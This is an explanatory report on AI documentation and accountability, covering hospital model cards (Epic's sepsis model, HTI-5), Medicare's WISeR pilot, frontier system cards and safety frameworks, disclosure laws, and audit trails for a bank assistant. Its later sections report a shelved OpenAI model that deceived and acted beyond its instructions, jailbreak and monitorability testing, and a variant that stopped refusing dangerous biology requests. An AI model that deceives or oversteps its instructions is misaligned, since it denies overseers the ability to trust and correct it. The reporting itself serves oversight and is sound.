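The model missed 67% of the sepsis cases, though it produced alerts in 18% of all stays. Only 12% of the alerts were for patients who had sepsis, so staff would have had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one case. In many of the sepsis cases it flagged, doctors had already begun treatment. The model flagged only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics promptly, the patients an alert is most likely to help.

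A model card might not have prevented this. Hospitals could already get Epic's figures, and a card repeating them would have described Epic's tests accurately but left readers too confident. The attributes describing where the figures came from would have been more useful. Epic had developed the model on about 405,000 patient encounters at three health organisations between 2013 and 2015. A careful committee would have wondered whether those results applied to its own patients several years later. It would also have looked for an external validation and, if that entry was blank, would have had good reason to test the model locally before switching on the alerts.

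The card could also have shown how Epic defined the start of sepsis and which inputs the model used. The inputs matter because some, such as orders for tests and drugs, reflect what doctors already suspect. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran et al., 2024) found that the model's AUC at Michigan was 0.87 for predictions from the whole hospital stay, 0.62 for those made before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.53 for those made before a doctor ordered a blood culture. A single AUC on a card would not show this difference unless the developer also said when the predictions were made.

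No developer's card could have told a hospital how many of its own alerts would be correct. That share depends on how common sepsis is among its patients:

share of alerts that are correct = (s × p) / (s × p + (1 − c) × (1 − p))

Here s is the share of sepsis cases that trigger an alert, c is the share of patients without sepsis who trigger none, and p is the share of all patients who have sepsis. At Michigan, s was 33%, c was 83% and p was about 7%, so 12% of alerts were correct. At a hospital with the same s and c where only 3% of patients had sepsis, about 6% of alerts would be correct. In practice, s and c would probably change too.

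The California letter cites the Michigan study and a 2022 article by Casey Ross in STAT, a health news outlet, on Epic's overhaul of the model. Ross reported that Epic was changing the model's inputs and its definition of sepsis onset, and was advising hospitals to train the model on their own data before using it. The changes followed outside testing and press coverage, more than two years before hospitals had any right to source attributes. Retraining the model at each hospital also makes a central card less informative, because each hospital's version needs its own record of data and results.

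Another of the letter's examples is better suited to a card. A 2019 study in *Science* examined an algorithm that hospitals and insurers used to select patients for extra care. The algorithm used predicted healthcare costs as a measure of medical need. Because Black patients had less access to care, less was spent on them, and the algorithm underestimated how ill they were. A card that gave the tool's output as "expected cost next year" would have given a reader the main clue without any testing, though someone would still have had to see why cost is a poor measure of illness.

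### The case for removal

ONC gave four reasons in the proposed rule, and the California Department of Justice quotes and answers each one. ONC argued that most clinicians lack the time or technical background to use source attributes, and that no public evidence showed "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had accessed, recorded or modified one. It also said no published research showed that the attributes had improved how hospitals evaluate or use AI. Certified developers had complained that technology companies selling similar tools outside the certification programme did not face the same duties. Finally, ONC expected removing the burden to encourage innovation.

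The point about clinicians is convincing. A nurse who receives an alert at night needs to decide whether to call a doctor, and will not stop to read about training data. Some participants in Boyd's datasheet experiment did not read the datasheet even though they were planning a project and had been handed it, and a doctor with a full ward has much less reason to look.

The complaint about unequal treatment is also reasonable. If a hospital bought one sepsis tool from its record supplier and another from a start-up, HTI-1 would guarantee the hospital a model card only for the first. The California Department of Justice replies that certified software is so common that its standards influence the whole industry. That is a good reason to keep the standard, but it does little to help a developer who has to pay for compliance when a competitor does not.

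The evidence on cost is weak. Pennic reports that the final rule will save an estimated $1.55 billion. This is a present value, meaning what a stream of future savings is worth today. The estimate assumes savings of $108.1 million a year for ever, discounted at 7% a year, and the value of such a stream is the yearly amount divided by the discount rate:

$108.1 million / 0.07 ≈ $1.54 billion

The yearly figure covers the whole rule, including all 14 deleted criteria, so it doesn't show how much the model cards alone cost. Many developers had already paid to build the screens and gather the information, so removing the rule saves them only the cost of upkeep and of cards for new tools. The rural hospitals' association NRHA, which supported HTI-1 partly for its transparency about algorithms, told ONC that its members had also made significant investments to comply, including in certified decision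 support.

The EHR Association (2026), which represents the software developers, welcomed several changes in the final rule and said they would help developers and healthcare providers. Its statement does not mention model cards.

### Who the readers were

According to Nonalgorithmic, a large majority of the public comments opposed removing the cards. Some commenters argued that the cards were useful to the committees that buy tools, approve them and investigate problems, and that clinicians had never been the main readers. A committee can use the cards to compare two products before the hospital signs a contract, and later to compare what the developer promised with what the tool did.

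This better explains how a card could protect patients. If a committee reads one card and decides not to buy a tool that nobody has tested on surgical patients, it protects every surgical patient in the hospital, even if no nurse opens the card. But ONC's claim mentioned administrators as well as clinicians, so saying that committees were the intended readers does not show whether they read the cards.

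In August 2022, the California Department of Justice began an inquiry into hospitals' use of decision-making tools. Many hospitals said they relied on the vendor's word that a tool was ethical and unbiased. They generally had little insight into how vendors built their models, often because vendors treated the details as trade secrets. Some had removed race from their data but reported no check on whether this affected bias. These answers show that hospitals needed better information, but not whether model cards met that need, since the inquiry began more than two years before the card requirement took effect. Hospitals that use a card still rely on the vendor's word, although a specific figure is easier to check than a general assurance of fairness.

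The letter's other evidence comes from the Coalition for Health AI, whose members include health systems and technology companies. The coalition collected more than 150 responses from members in March 2025, and about 90% rated transparency about AI as important. Support was particularly high for disclosing limitations and for testing tools for bias in real use. But people who join such a coalition are likely to care about transparency already, and almost anyone would call it important when asked. The survey measured approval of transparency, not whether anyone had read a source attribute.

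The coalition has also put its own model card into use at 36 health systems, including Kaiser Permanente and UMass Memorial. This is stronger evidence of demand, because a pilot takes staff time. But the letter includes no case in which a card led a hospital to reject a tool, change its threshold or limit which patients it covered.

Hospitals also differ in their ability to act on a card. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong and colleagues, 2025) analysed a 2023 survey and found that 65% of hospitals used predictive models, and that 79% of those had models from their record software supplier. About 61% of the hospitals using models had tested them for accuracy on their own data, and 44% had tested them for bias. Hospitals with high operating margins were more likely to run such tests. A rich hospital can make up for a missing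 card by testing the tool itself, whereas a poor hospital may have no other information than the card and is less likely to employ someone who can interpret it.

### What missing usage data can prove

ONC's strongest claim was that no public evidence showed anyone opening a source attribute. This lack of evidence would count for more if use of the cards usually became public, but hospitals do not normally announce that a committee has read a document, and HTI-1 did not require anyone to publish usage figures. The proposal also appeared less than 12 months after the requirement began, so researchers had little time to run and publish a study.

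Suppose someone thought it equally likely that committees used the cards regularly and that nobody used them. Suppose also that regular use would have had a 10% chance of producing public evidence by December 2025. Finding no evidence should then lower the probability of regular use only slightly:

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 47%

If the chance of seeing evidence had been 90%, the same lack of evidence would have lowered the probability to about 9%. The first case seems much closer to the truth. ONC could have gathered better evidence by asking a few developers for access counts, because hospital software commonly logs what users open. Those counts would still miss a committee that read a printed copy or received the information by email.

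Supporters of the cards could have disproved the claim about "a single" doctor, nurse or administrator with one documented example, but the California letter does not provide one. According to the letter, providers affirmed the importance of clear information from vendors, which is a different claim. It is disappointing that, after a year of compulsory cards, neither side could say how often anyone opened them.

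The letter's best suggestion is to revise the cards if providers find them hard to use. ONC could have kept a full version for committees, given clinicians two or three lines on when not to trust the tool, and collected usage figures for a couple of years. This would have put some burden on developers, but it would have produced the evidence that ONC said was missing.

### What remains after HTI-5

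According to Nonalgorithmic, one of ONC's final reasons was its view that algorithm safety is a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the federal nondiscrimination rule. The FDA reviews many AI products as medical devices, but many decision support tools inside health records fall outside that review.

Public documentation for devices that the FDA does review has also had large gaps. *How medical AI devices are evaluated* (Wu et al., 2021) examined the public summaries of 130 AI devices that the agency had cleared or approved. For 126 devices, the developers reported only retrospective tests, which use data collected before the evaluation. The summaries for 93 devices did not report a test at more than one site, and 59 summaries gave no sample size. Manufacturers may have given the FDA more information than the summaries contain, but a hospital deciding what to buy would not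 see it.

The nondiscrimination rule under section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act requires hospitals to make reasonable efforts to identify decision support tools that use race, sex, age, disability or similar characteristics as inputs. HTI-1 made developers of certified software disclose several of these inputs. After 28 December, developers will no longer have this duty, but hospitals will still have to identify the tools. This is probably the clearest drawback of HTI-5, and it does not depend on how many clinicians opened a model card.

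Hospitals can still demand the same 31 items in their purchase contracts, as Nonalgorithmic recommends, and ask for them again at every update. A contract could work better than the federal rule if it gave the hospital a refund when the developer's figures proved wrong. Large hospital groups have the bargaining power to get such terms, but a small rural hospital may have to accept the supplier's standard contract.

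Consumer law is another option. The California letter mentions a 2024 settlement between the Texas attorney general and a healthcare AI company over allegedly false claims about its products. A written card makes such cases easier to bring because it records what the developer claimed and when, so it could be worth keeping even if nobody reads it until something goes wrong.

### Medicare's WISeR pilot

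WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) is a Medicare pilot that should produce records of what an AI tool recommended and what people then decided, which a model card cannot provide. It started on 1 January 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Doctors there now need advance approval for 13 kinds of service if they want assurance that Medicare will pay.

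Six private companies use AI to help assess the requests, and a human clinician must review every denial. The companies earn a share of the spending they prevent. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, sued the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) for records about the pilot. EFF's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violation of the Freedom of Information Act* (2026) puts the companies' share at up to 20%.

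The best-known figures on human review come from Texas, where WISeR approved 62% of requests initially and 84% after human review. If reviewers only turned refusals into approvals, they reversed about 58% of the initial refusals (22 of every 38). The figures appear in EFF's complaint of 25 March 2026, which attributes them to officials and cites reporting by the *Washington Post*. EFF filed the complaint before CMS had released any records, so Nonalgorithmic is wrong to present the figures as a product of the records EFF obtained. EFF's own account of the first release, in September, does not give the rate at which reviewers changed the AI's answer.

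The Texas figures are also hard to interpret. The AI may have been wrong in more than half of the cases it did not approve, or it may have been cautious, approving only the easy requests and passing everything doubtful to a person. A high rate of changed answers would then be normal and even desirable. To tell which happened, an auditor would need the AI's output for each request, the reviewer's decision and reasons, and the result of any appeal. Reviewers can also be too willing to agree with the software, as EFF points out, so the remaining 16% of refusals are not necessarily correct.

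The records EFF published in September 2026, about 1,000 pages, are more informative about how the companies ran the pilot. They include a status report on one request that had gone unanswered for 83 days, although CMS says companies should respond within 72 hours. Two companies together denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months. Quality scores are supposed to discourage wrongful denials, but a poor score reduces a company's payment rate by only 5% to 10%.

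According to one document, Innovaccer, the company handling Ohio, told CMS about a month before the launch that its software was not fully ready and that it would approve every request automatically until the software was ready. An approval rate calculated from such data would count those approvals with the rest, even though they would not reflect the AI's judgement.

*New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare's AI Experiment* (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026) announced a second release of more than 800 pages on 27 October. The release includes letters CMS sent to four of the six companies between January and March. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* quotes several of them. CMS told Genzeon, in New Jersey, that 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter. It told Virtix Health, in Washington, that some decision letters were blank or incomplete and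 that its "denial patterns" raised questions. After Innovaccer missed an extended deadline for opening its online portal, CMS demanded a plan to fix the problem and threatened to withhold payments.

These letters are evidence of accountability between CMS and its contractors. CMS received records, judged them and demanded changes within weeks. Genzeon took "full responsibility" for its backlog and said it had resolved most of the causes. Zyter, in Arizona, had sent no decision letters. It blamed technical problems and a compressed start, and said these had not affected its clinical reviews. As Hanson notes, the letters do not establish whether the problems caused patients to lose necessary care.

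They also do not explain any individual decision. EFF had asked for tests of the software's accuracy and bias, but the list of released documents on EFF's case page does not identify any. In September, EFF still described the companies' AI systems as largely unknown.

The public had to wait much longer than CMS for the records. EFF requested them on 29 January. CMS missed the legal deadline, and EFF had still received no documents when it sued in March. The first release came more than seven months after the request. By then the Senate had voted, 50 to 46, against taking up a resolution to repeal WISeR.

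## System cards from the leading AI laboratories

A developer of hospital software could satisfy the American rule with a few screens of text, but the companies behind the most capable general-purpose models publish much more. A system card is the report an AI laboratory releases with a new model, describing the model's safety tests and safeguards. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on one card from the AI company Anthropic, gives the card's length as more than 200 pages. OpenAI published a system card for GPT-4 in March 2023, and Anthropic uses the same name. Google calls its version a model card and has published separate reports on the most serious risks.

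### Why a system needs its own card

A model card describes a trained model, but people use a product, which may add filters, instructions and monitoring to that model. Anthropic's *System Card* of 1 September 2026 covers one model released in two forms. Claude Fable 5.1 is for general use and has extra safeguards that stop it doing certain tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5.1 is the same model without Fable's classifiers, which are separate programs that look for dangerous content. A card about the model alone would be identical for both forms, although someone asking for help with a cyberattack could get very different answers from each.

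System cards also cover subjects that the 2019 model card format left out. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes tests of the model's resistance to jailbreaks (prompts written to get round its refusals), its obedience to restrictions, and its honesty with users when its search tool is broken. Almost 30 pages concern monitorability, which is how well someone can detect misbehaviour by reading the model's written reasoning. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) notes that the card reports a substantial decline in monitorability, which a company writing pure advertising would have left out.

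Anthropic's system cards come with a dated list of corrections. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the company withheld from general release, came out on 7 April. A day later, Anthropic removed a quotation that it had attributed to the new model but came from an older one, Claude Opus 4.6. In June, Anthropic published the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and two days later it corrected charts labelled with the wrong model's name. These mistakes are small, but they concern which model produced which output, the most basic thing that traceability should establish. The corrections are to Anthropic's credit, since Mamirov and colleagues found that major updates to a model rarely lead to matching updates in its documentation.

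### From a test result to a safeguard

The 2019 model card format includes test results but no rules for what developers should do about a bad one. The leading laboratories have written such rules for themselves: Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework tracks three kinds of dangerous capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. Before releasing a model that reaches High, OpenAI must have safeguards in place that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. A model that reaches Critical needs such safeguards during development as well. A group of employees reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation to the company's leaders, who decide.

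The thresholds are written descriptions, not test scores. For example, a model reaches High for self-improvement if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would, compared with how they worked in 2024. No single test measures that, so someone at the company has to judge whether the results meet the description. The 2025 version also allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

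A laboratory can release a model that has reached a risk threshold. According to InfoQ, GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated Critical for cybersecurity. In tests led by experts, it found previously unknown vulnerabilities in a browser and in the core of an operating system, and built working attacks on them. OpenAI launched it in September 2026. The framework allows such a release if OpenAI judges its own safeguards to be good enough.

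Anthropic's cards also rate overall risk. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 rates its alignment risk, the risk that the model acts against its developers' intentions, as very low but higher than for earlier Sonnet models. The comparison is more useful than the rating, because the risk could rise with each new model and still be rated "very low" every time.

### GPT-6.2 and biological threats

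OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents Astra as the model for the hardest projects and Sol as the efficient one for everyday work. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published the same day, covers both models. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) lists the ratings.

| Capability | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6.2 Sol |
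|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | High | High |
| Cybersecurity | Critical | Critical |
| AI self-improvement | High | Below High |

In biology, the High threshold concerns whether a model could meaningfully help someone with only basic training create a known biological or chemical threat. The card has separate evaluations for High and Critical. The High rating was expected, since OpenAI had begun treating models as High in biology in July 2025, at first as a precaution and without firm evidence that a model had met the threshold.

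The rating requires safeguards, and GPT-6.2 has two layers. OpenAI trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, and classifiers in the surrounding system then check for dangerous biological content. A request that gets past one layer may still be stopped by the other.

SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested both layers before the launch. According to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), SecureBio received access to several variants of the model on 26 October. One had the classifiers switched off, one had neither layer, and others had the full safeguards that customers would get. SecureBio found that Astra was highly capable in biology, but the results were mixed compared with earlier models and showed no sudden jump.

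The important finding was that the variant without classifiers rarely refused one set of dangerous requests, whereas earlier OpenAI models tested in the same way had refused them. SecureBio reported its first findings on 30 October. OpenAI sent updated versions on 6 November, and the corrected variant refused every request in the set. SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the launch.

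The variants with full safeguards had refused these requests throughout, so customers would probably not have noticed the fault. But with the first layer missing, a single failure of the classifiers would have left nothing to stop them.

### What an outsider can check

Anyone with an account can test whether the released model refuses a request, but a refusal doesn't show which safeguard layer worked or how much the model knows. To check the High rating, a tester needs the variant without safeguards, which only OpenAI can supply. SecureBio had 18 days between receiving access and delivering its final report. Readers also can't tell whether OpenAI ran tests that it left out of the card.

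Some ratings are easier to check than others. If a company's model finds a flaw in a browser, the browser's maker can reproduce it. The self-improvement rating is much harder to check, because an outsider would need to know how productive OpenAI's researchers are with Astra and how productive they were in 2024, and probably nobody outside the company does.

The length of the cards is also a problem. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who regularly reviews them, published *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) four days after the GPT-6.2 card came out. Mowshowitz says much of the card has to be there "in case something goes wrong" but looks as expected, and skips those parts. This is a sensible way to read a record that investigators may need later, but it means public scrutiny of the most powerful AI systems depends a good deal on a few people patient enough to find anything unexpected.

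### How complete the documentation is

The best-known measure is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities have run since 2023. It scores companies on how many of 100 items they disclose about their main foundation model, a large model that others can adapt to many uses. The items go well beyond safety tests, and in the first edition they included the wages that a company pays the people who label its data.

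| Edition | Companies | Average score | Where the information came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | The researchers searched public sources |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | The companies submitted reports |
| December 2025 | 13 | 40 | Seven companies submitted reports, and the researchers prepared six |

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) concludes that transparency has declined since 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were in the middle. Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power they used for training, and how people use the models after release.

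The fall of 18 points probably exaggerates the decline. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) added new items and made several old ones stricter, and four of the 13 companies were new. The earlier rise is also hard to interpret. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) used the same 100 items as the first edition, but companies now filled in reports, which could include previously unpublished information. According to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), Anthropic and xAI were among the companies that did not submit reports in 2025. A cautious reading is that average disclosure was low in both 2023 and 2025.

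Mamirov and colleagues reach a much more favorable result for the leading laboratories. Besides the 100 Hugging Face cards described earlier, they scored the public documentation of 50 models out of 100 points. Safety evaluation accounts for 25 of the points and critical risks, such as cyberattacks, for another 20. Their software searches the web for documents on each topic, and three language models classify the coverage as detailed, superficial or absent by majority vote. Scoring all 50 models cost less than $3.

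xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic reached about 80%, and most providers were below 60%. The largest losses came from deception, hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and child safety. Each of these topics is worth four points, so 50 models could lose at most 200 points on each. They lost 148 points on deception, or 74% of what was available, 124 on hallucinations (62%) and 116 on child safety (58%).

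xAI does well here but comes joint last in the Stanford index. This is partly because the index scored xAI on Grok 3, whereas Mamirov and colleagues also looked at the card for the later Grok 4.1, which covers refusals and dangerous uses at length. The results probably also differ because the index includes data, labour and effects on society, and safety cards contain little information on these.

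The scoring by Mamirov and colleagues also has weaknesses. The three language models rate how much a document contains on a topic, so a detailed description of a bad test would earn full marks. Risk mitigation is worth only four points, so a company could describe every danger at length, leave out what it did about them and still score 96%. The paper gives the number of topics in its framework as 23, but its table lists 36. The scoring is an easy way to find missing topics, but a poor guide to which laboratory is safest.

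### Late and missing cards in 2025

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google, OpenAI, xAI and other companies promised governments that they would report publicly on their models' capabilities and risks. Three releases in the following year were tests of whether the companies would keep that promise.

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on 25 March 2025 and published a model card about three weeks later, when many people were already using the model. Google said that the first release was experimental and that documentation would follow when the model became generally available. The first card was short, and critics complained that it gave few safety results. In August, 60 British politicians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking the Seoul commitments.

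OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card. A spokesperson told the news site TechCrunch that it was "not a frontier model", meaning that it did not extend what the most capable models could do. Exempting such models is reasonable if someone outside the company decides which models qualify, but OpenAI made that decision itself, and readers had no safety report they could use to check it.

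xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, when it was among the strongest models in the world, and published a card on 20 August, six weeks later. Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI, had written in the meantime that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. But nobody outside could see the results, and employees of rival laboratories criticised the omission in public.

In all three cases the only penalty was embarrassment. It may have sped up the publication of the two cards that did appear, but there is no sign that it led anyone to withdraw or change a model.

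### What the law now requires

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Such a company must publish a safety framework and follow it. It must also publish a report by the time it releases a new frontier model or a substantially changed version of an existing one. The report, which can be a system card, must summarise the company's assessment of catastrophic risks and state how far outside evaluators took part.

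The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Companies may remove trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but they must describe the kind of information they removed, justify removing it and keep the full version for five years. Calling a model "experimental" would probably not excuse a delay today, since the duty applies once a company makes the model available to others, unless those others are mainly helping to develop or evaluate it.

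SB 53 also makes the promises in a company's own framework enforceable. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law with GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. OpenAI had rated the model High for cybersecurity. The group argued that the framework therefore required safeguards against the model itself misbehaving, and that OpenAI had released it without them. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were required only for models that could also act on their own for long periods. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

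Whoever was right, the complaint shows a practical use for publication. The watchdog could point to a possible contradiction between OpenAI's card and its framework only because the company had published both. The case also gives companies an incentive to write vaguer frameworks. SB 53 lets them revise a framework as long as they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

The European Union relies more on documents that aren't public. Since 2 August 2025, its AI Act has required providers of new general-purpose models to keep technical documentation on how they built and tested each model. Providers must give this documentation to the EU's AI Office on request, and give companies that build on the model the information those companies need. The public gets a summary of the training content. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate and reduce serious risks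 and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations.

In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice that sets out one way to comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign it fill in a standard form about each model. For models with systemic risk, they also send the AI Office a report that explains why they consider the risks acceptable. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act.

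The AI Office is better placed than the public to judge a safety report, because it can demand further information and evaluate the model. But the Office's assessment does not help a hospital choose between two models. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), which assesses 13 organisations, warns that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly favour private disclosure, which it argues cannot replace public information.

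The Commission could not enforce the duties on general-purpose models until 2 August 2026, a year after they took effect. It can now fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in turnover, the maximum would be $600 million, compared with California's $1 million.

### The model that OpenAI did not release

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said this was because the model showed what the company considered high levels of deception and would go beyond its instructions without checking back. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, reports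 that people had expected a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, particularly at working without human help.

Giving up a launch a few weeks before the date is expensive, so this is strong evidence that internal testing can change what a company does. It isn't evidence that system cards can, because OpenAI made the decision before the public had read anything about the tests, and confirmed it only after the *Wall Street Journal* had reported it. SB 53 requires a public report when a company releases a model, but not when it shelves one, so no law required a card for the most consequential safety tests of the year.

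The published thresholds do not seem to have decided the matter either. Deception is not one of the three categories that OpenAI rates as High or Critical. The company held GPT-6.1 Astra to some other standard for alignment. The High and Critical ratings of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra do not show how close those models came to failing that standard. To judge this from the alignment results in the cards, a reader would also need to know the pass mark.

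The prospect of publishing a card might still have influenced OpenAI. If it had released GPT-6.1 Astra, it would have had to write a card and either describe the deception or risk making a misleading statement. Managers who know they will have to publish a result have a reason to take it seriously. This is the best argument that cards improve conduct, and it is plausible. However, Jain's explanation was about the model's behaviour and does not show that a future card played any part.

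The SecureBio test is a clearer case, because the dates are on record. SecureBio's private access before the launch led to a repair within about a week. It published its account on 2 December, more than two weeks after the release. Publication came too late to cause the repair, but it let others learn about the fault and look for it in later models.

### The resignation of David Robinson

David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned a few days after the company shelved the model. He had worked there for three and a half years and, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), wrote the reports for 12 launches. He explained his decision in an essay in *The Atlantic* on 3 October. *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (Simon, 2026) reports that he told the American broadcaster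 NPR that OpenAI's "culture is broken".

Robinson's main criticism was of OpenAI's trial-and-error approach, in which it releases a system, looks for problems and improves its safeguards in response. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his argument that this approach "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures grow as systems become more capable. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) gives the example of OpenAI's failure to stop its AI going rogue during testing.

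In *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, Constantin (2026) reports that Robinson, the departing staffer, wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants, using layers of backup and slow, careful planning so that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster. Robinson called his former colleagues smart and hard-working but wrote that the company "sprints from one launch to the next".

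An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving the live monitoring of its models. OpenAI also said it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage.

Robinson is one former employee, and others who stayed may see things differently. But few people were better placed to know whether writing the reports made the company more careful, and after 12 launches he thought the company was not careful enough. The criticism these outlets quote is about pace and planning, not false statements in the reports, and a card can be accurate even if its main author considers the work it describes rushed.

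His departure came within a week of OpenAI's decision to give up a major launch for safety reasons. The two events are compatible, because a final test can catch a bad model even at a company that is moving too fast. Robinson's point about backup was that nobody should have to rely on that test. More work with outside testers should be the easiest of OpenAI's promised improvements to verify, since SB 53 requires the company's reports to state the extent of those testers' involvement and readers can compare one card with the next.

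## An audit trail for a bank's language-model assistant

A system card is little help with a complaint about one conversation months after a model's release, because by then the company using the model has probably added its own instructions and documents and changed them several times. Ojewale and colleagues use such a complaint as one of the two scenarios in their proposal for audit trails. A bank's assistant, built on a large language model, gives a customer unsuitable mortgage advice, and the bank has to find out which model, prompt and settings were live at the time and who approved them. Without a trail, its staff would have to piece this together from old tickets and memory.

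### What the trail records

The proposed design has three layers, called capture, store and use. The capture layer relies on emitters, small pieces of code attached to tools that the bank's engineers already use. When training ends, an emitter in the training software sends an event containing the settings and test results. Another emitter, in the web server, sends an event for every question and answer.

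Software can't detect a manager's judgement, so people need a way to add entries themselves. Ojewale and colleagues built a Python prototype with three commands for this. "Approve" authorises an action, such as releasing a model version. "Waive" allows an exception to the usual controls for a limited time or purpose. "Attest" records a statement, for example that the bank has a licence for its training data.

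| Stage | What the bank or its supplier records |
|---|---|
| Choosing a model and data | The base model; the origin, version and size of each dataset |
| Training and testing | Code version, settings, test results |
| Release decision | Who approved it, for what use, with what conditions or waivers |
| Deployment | Model version, prompt, settings, documents and tools the assistant can use, safety filters, which customers have access, who can change or withdraw it |
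| Operation | Basic facts about each conversation, regular checks, complaints and the response to them |

Every event has the same core fields: an event number, the time, the system, the person or program that acted, the type of event, and identifiers for the model, dataset and deployment. Each event also has a details field, two hashes (explained below) and an optional digital signature. An industry can add its own rules, such as requiring an approval before any deployment.

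Fixed fields make a long trail easier to search. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) describe a similar recorder for AI agents in *Agent Flight Recorder* and tested it on failures they planted in artificial logs. A search of a plain log for one safety check returned 79 matches, only one of them relevant, while a search on a named field returned just the relevant entry. They wrote the test questions themselves and compared their recorder with a very basic log, so the advantage over a bank's existing system would probably be smaller.

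The sample log that comes with the Python prototype registers a dataset of film reviews as version "latest", which might refer to different data a year later. The prototype can record a hash of the dataset, which would solve the problem, but this is optional.

### The entries that would settle the complaint

Suppose that on 14 May the assistant recommended an interest-only mortgage to a self-employed customer who could not afford to repay it. An auditor filters the trail by the assistant's deployment number and finds these entries.

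| Date | Event | Who | Details |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March | Evaluation | Test software | Model 2.3 passes on general questions; no tests with self-employed customers |
| 10 March | Approval | Head of mortgages | Model 2.3 with prompt 7, to explain products but not recommend them |
| 12 March | Deployment | Release software | Model 2.3 and prompt 7 go live |
| 2 May | Waiver | Product manager | Recommendations allowed until 31 May if the assistant refers customers to an adviser |
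| 9 May | Settings changed | Engineer | Prompt 8 replaces prompt 7 |
| 14 May | Request and response | Web server | The customer's conversation |

The auditor then compares the two prompts. Prompt 8 lets the assistant recommend mortgages, but the engineer left out the instruction to refer customers to an adviser. The product manager had allowed recommendations only with that instruction, and the trail contains no approval of prompt 8 itself. These records answer the bank's question about which version was live and who approved it. The product manager is at least as responsible as the engineer, who is easier to blame, because the manager allowed recommendations without any tests on self-employed customers.

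The trail doesn't show that prompt 8 caused the bad advice, because the assistant might have recommended the same mortgage under prompt 7. Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge that a trail establishes the order of events but not their causes, and that the bank would still have to analyse its logs and interview staff.

The last entry also leaves out the full conversation. For privacy, the prototype keeps only hashes of the question and the answer, with an optional short preview that it can hide. The auditor has to get the conversation from a separate log or from the customer, and can then use the hashes to confirm that the copy is exact.

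### How a hash chain exposes changes

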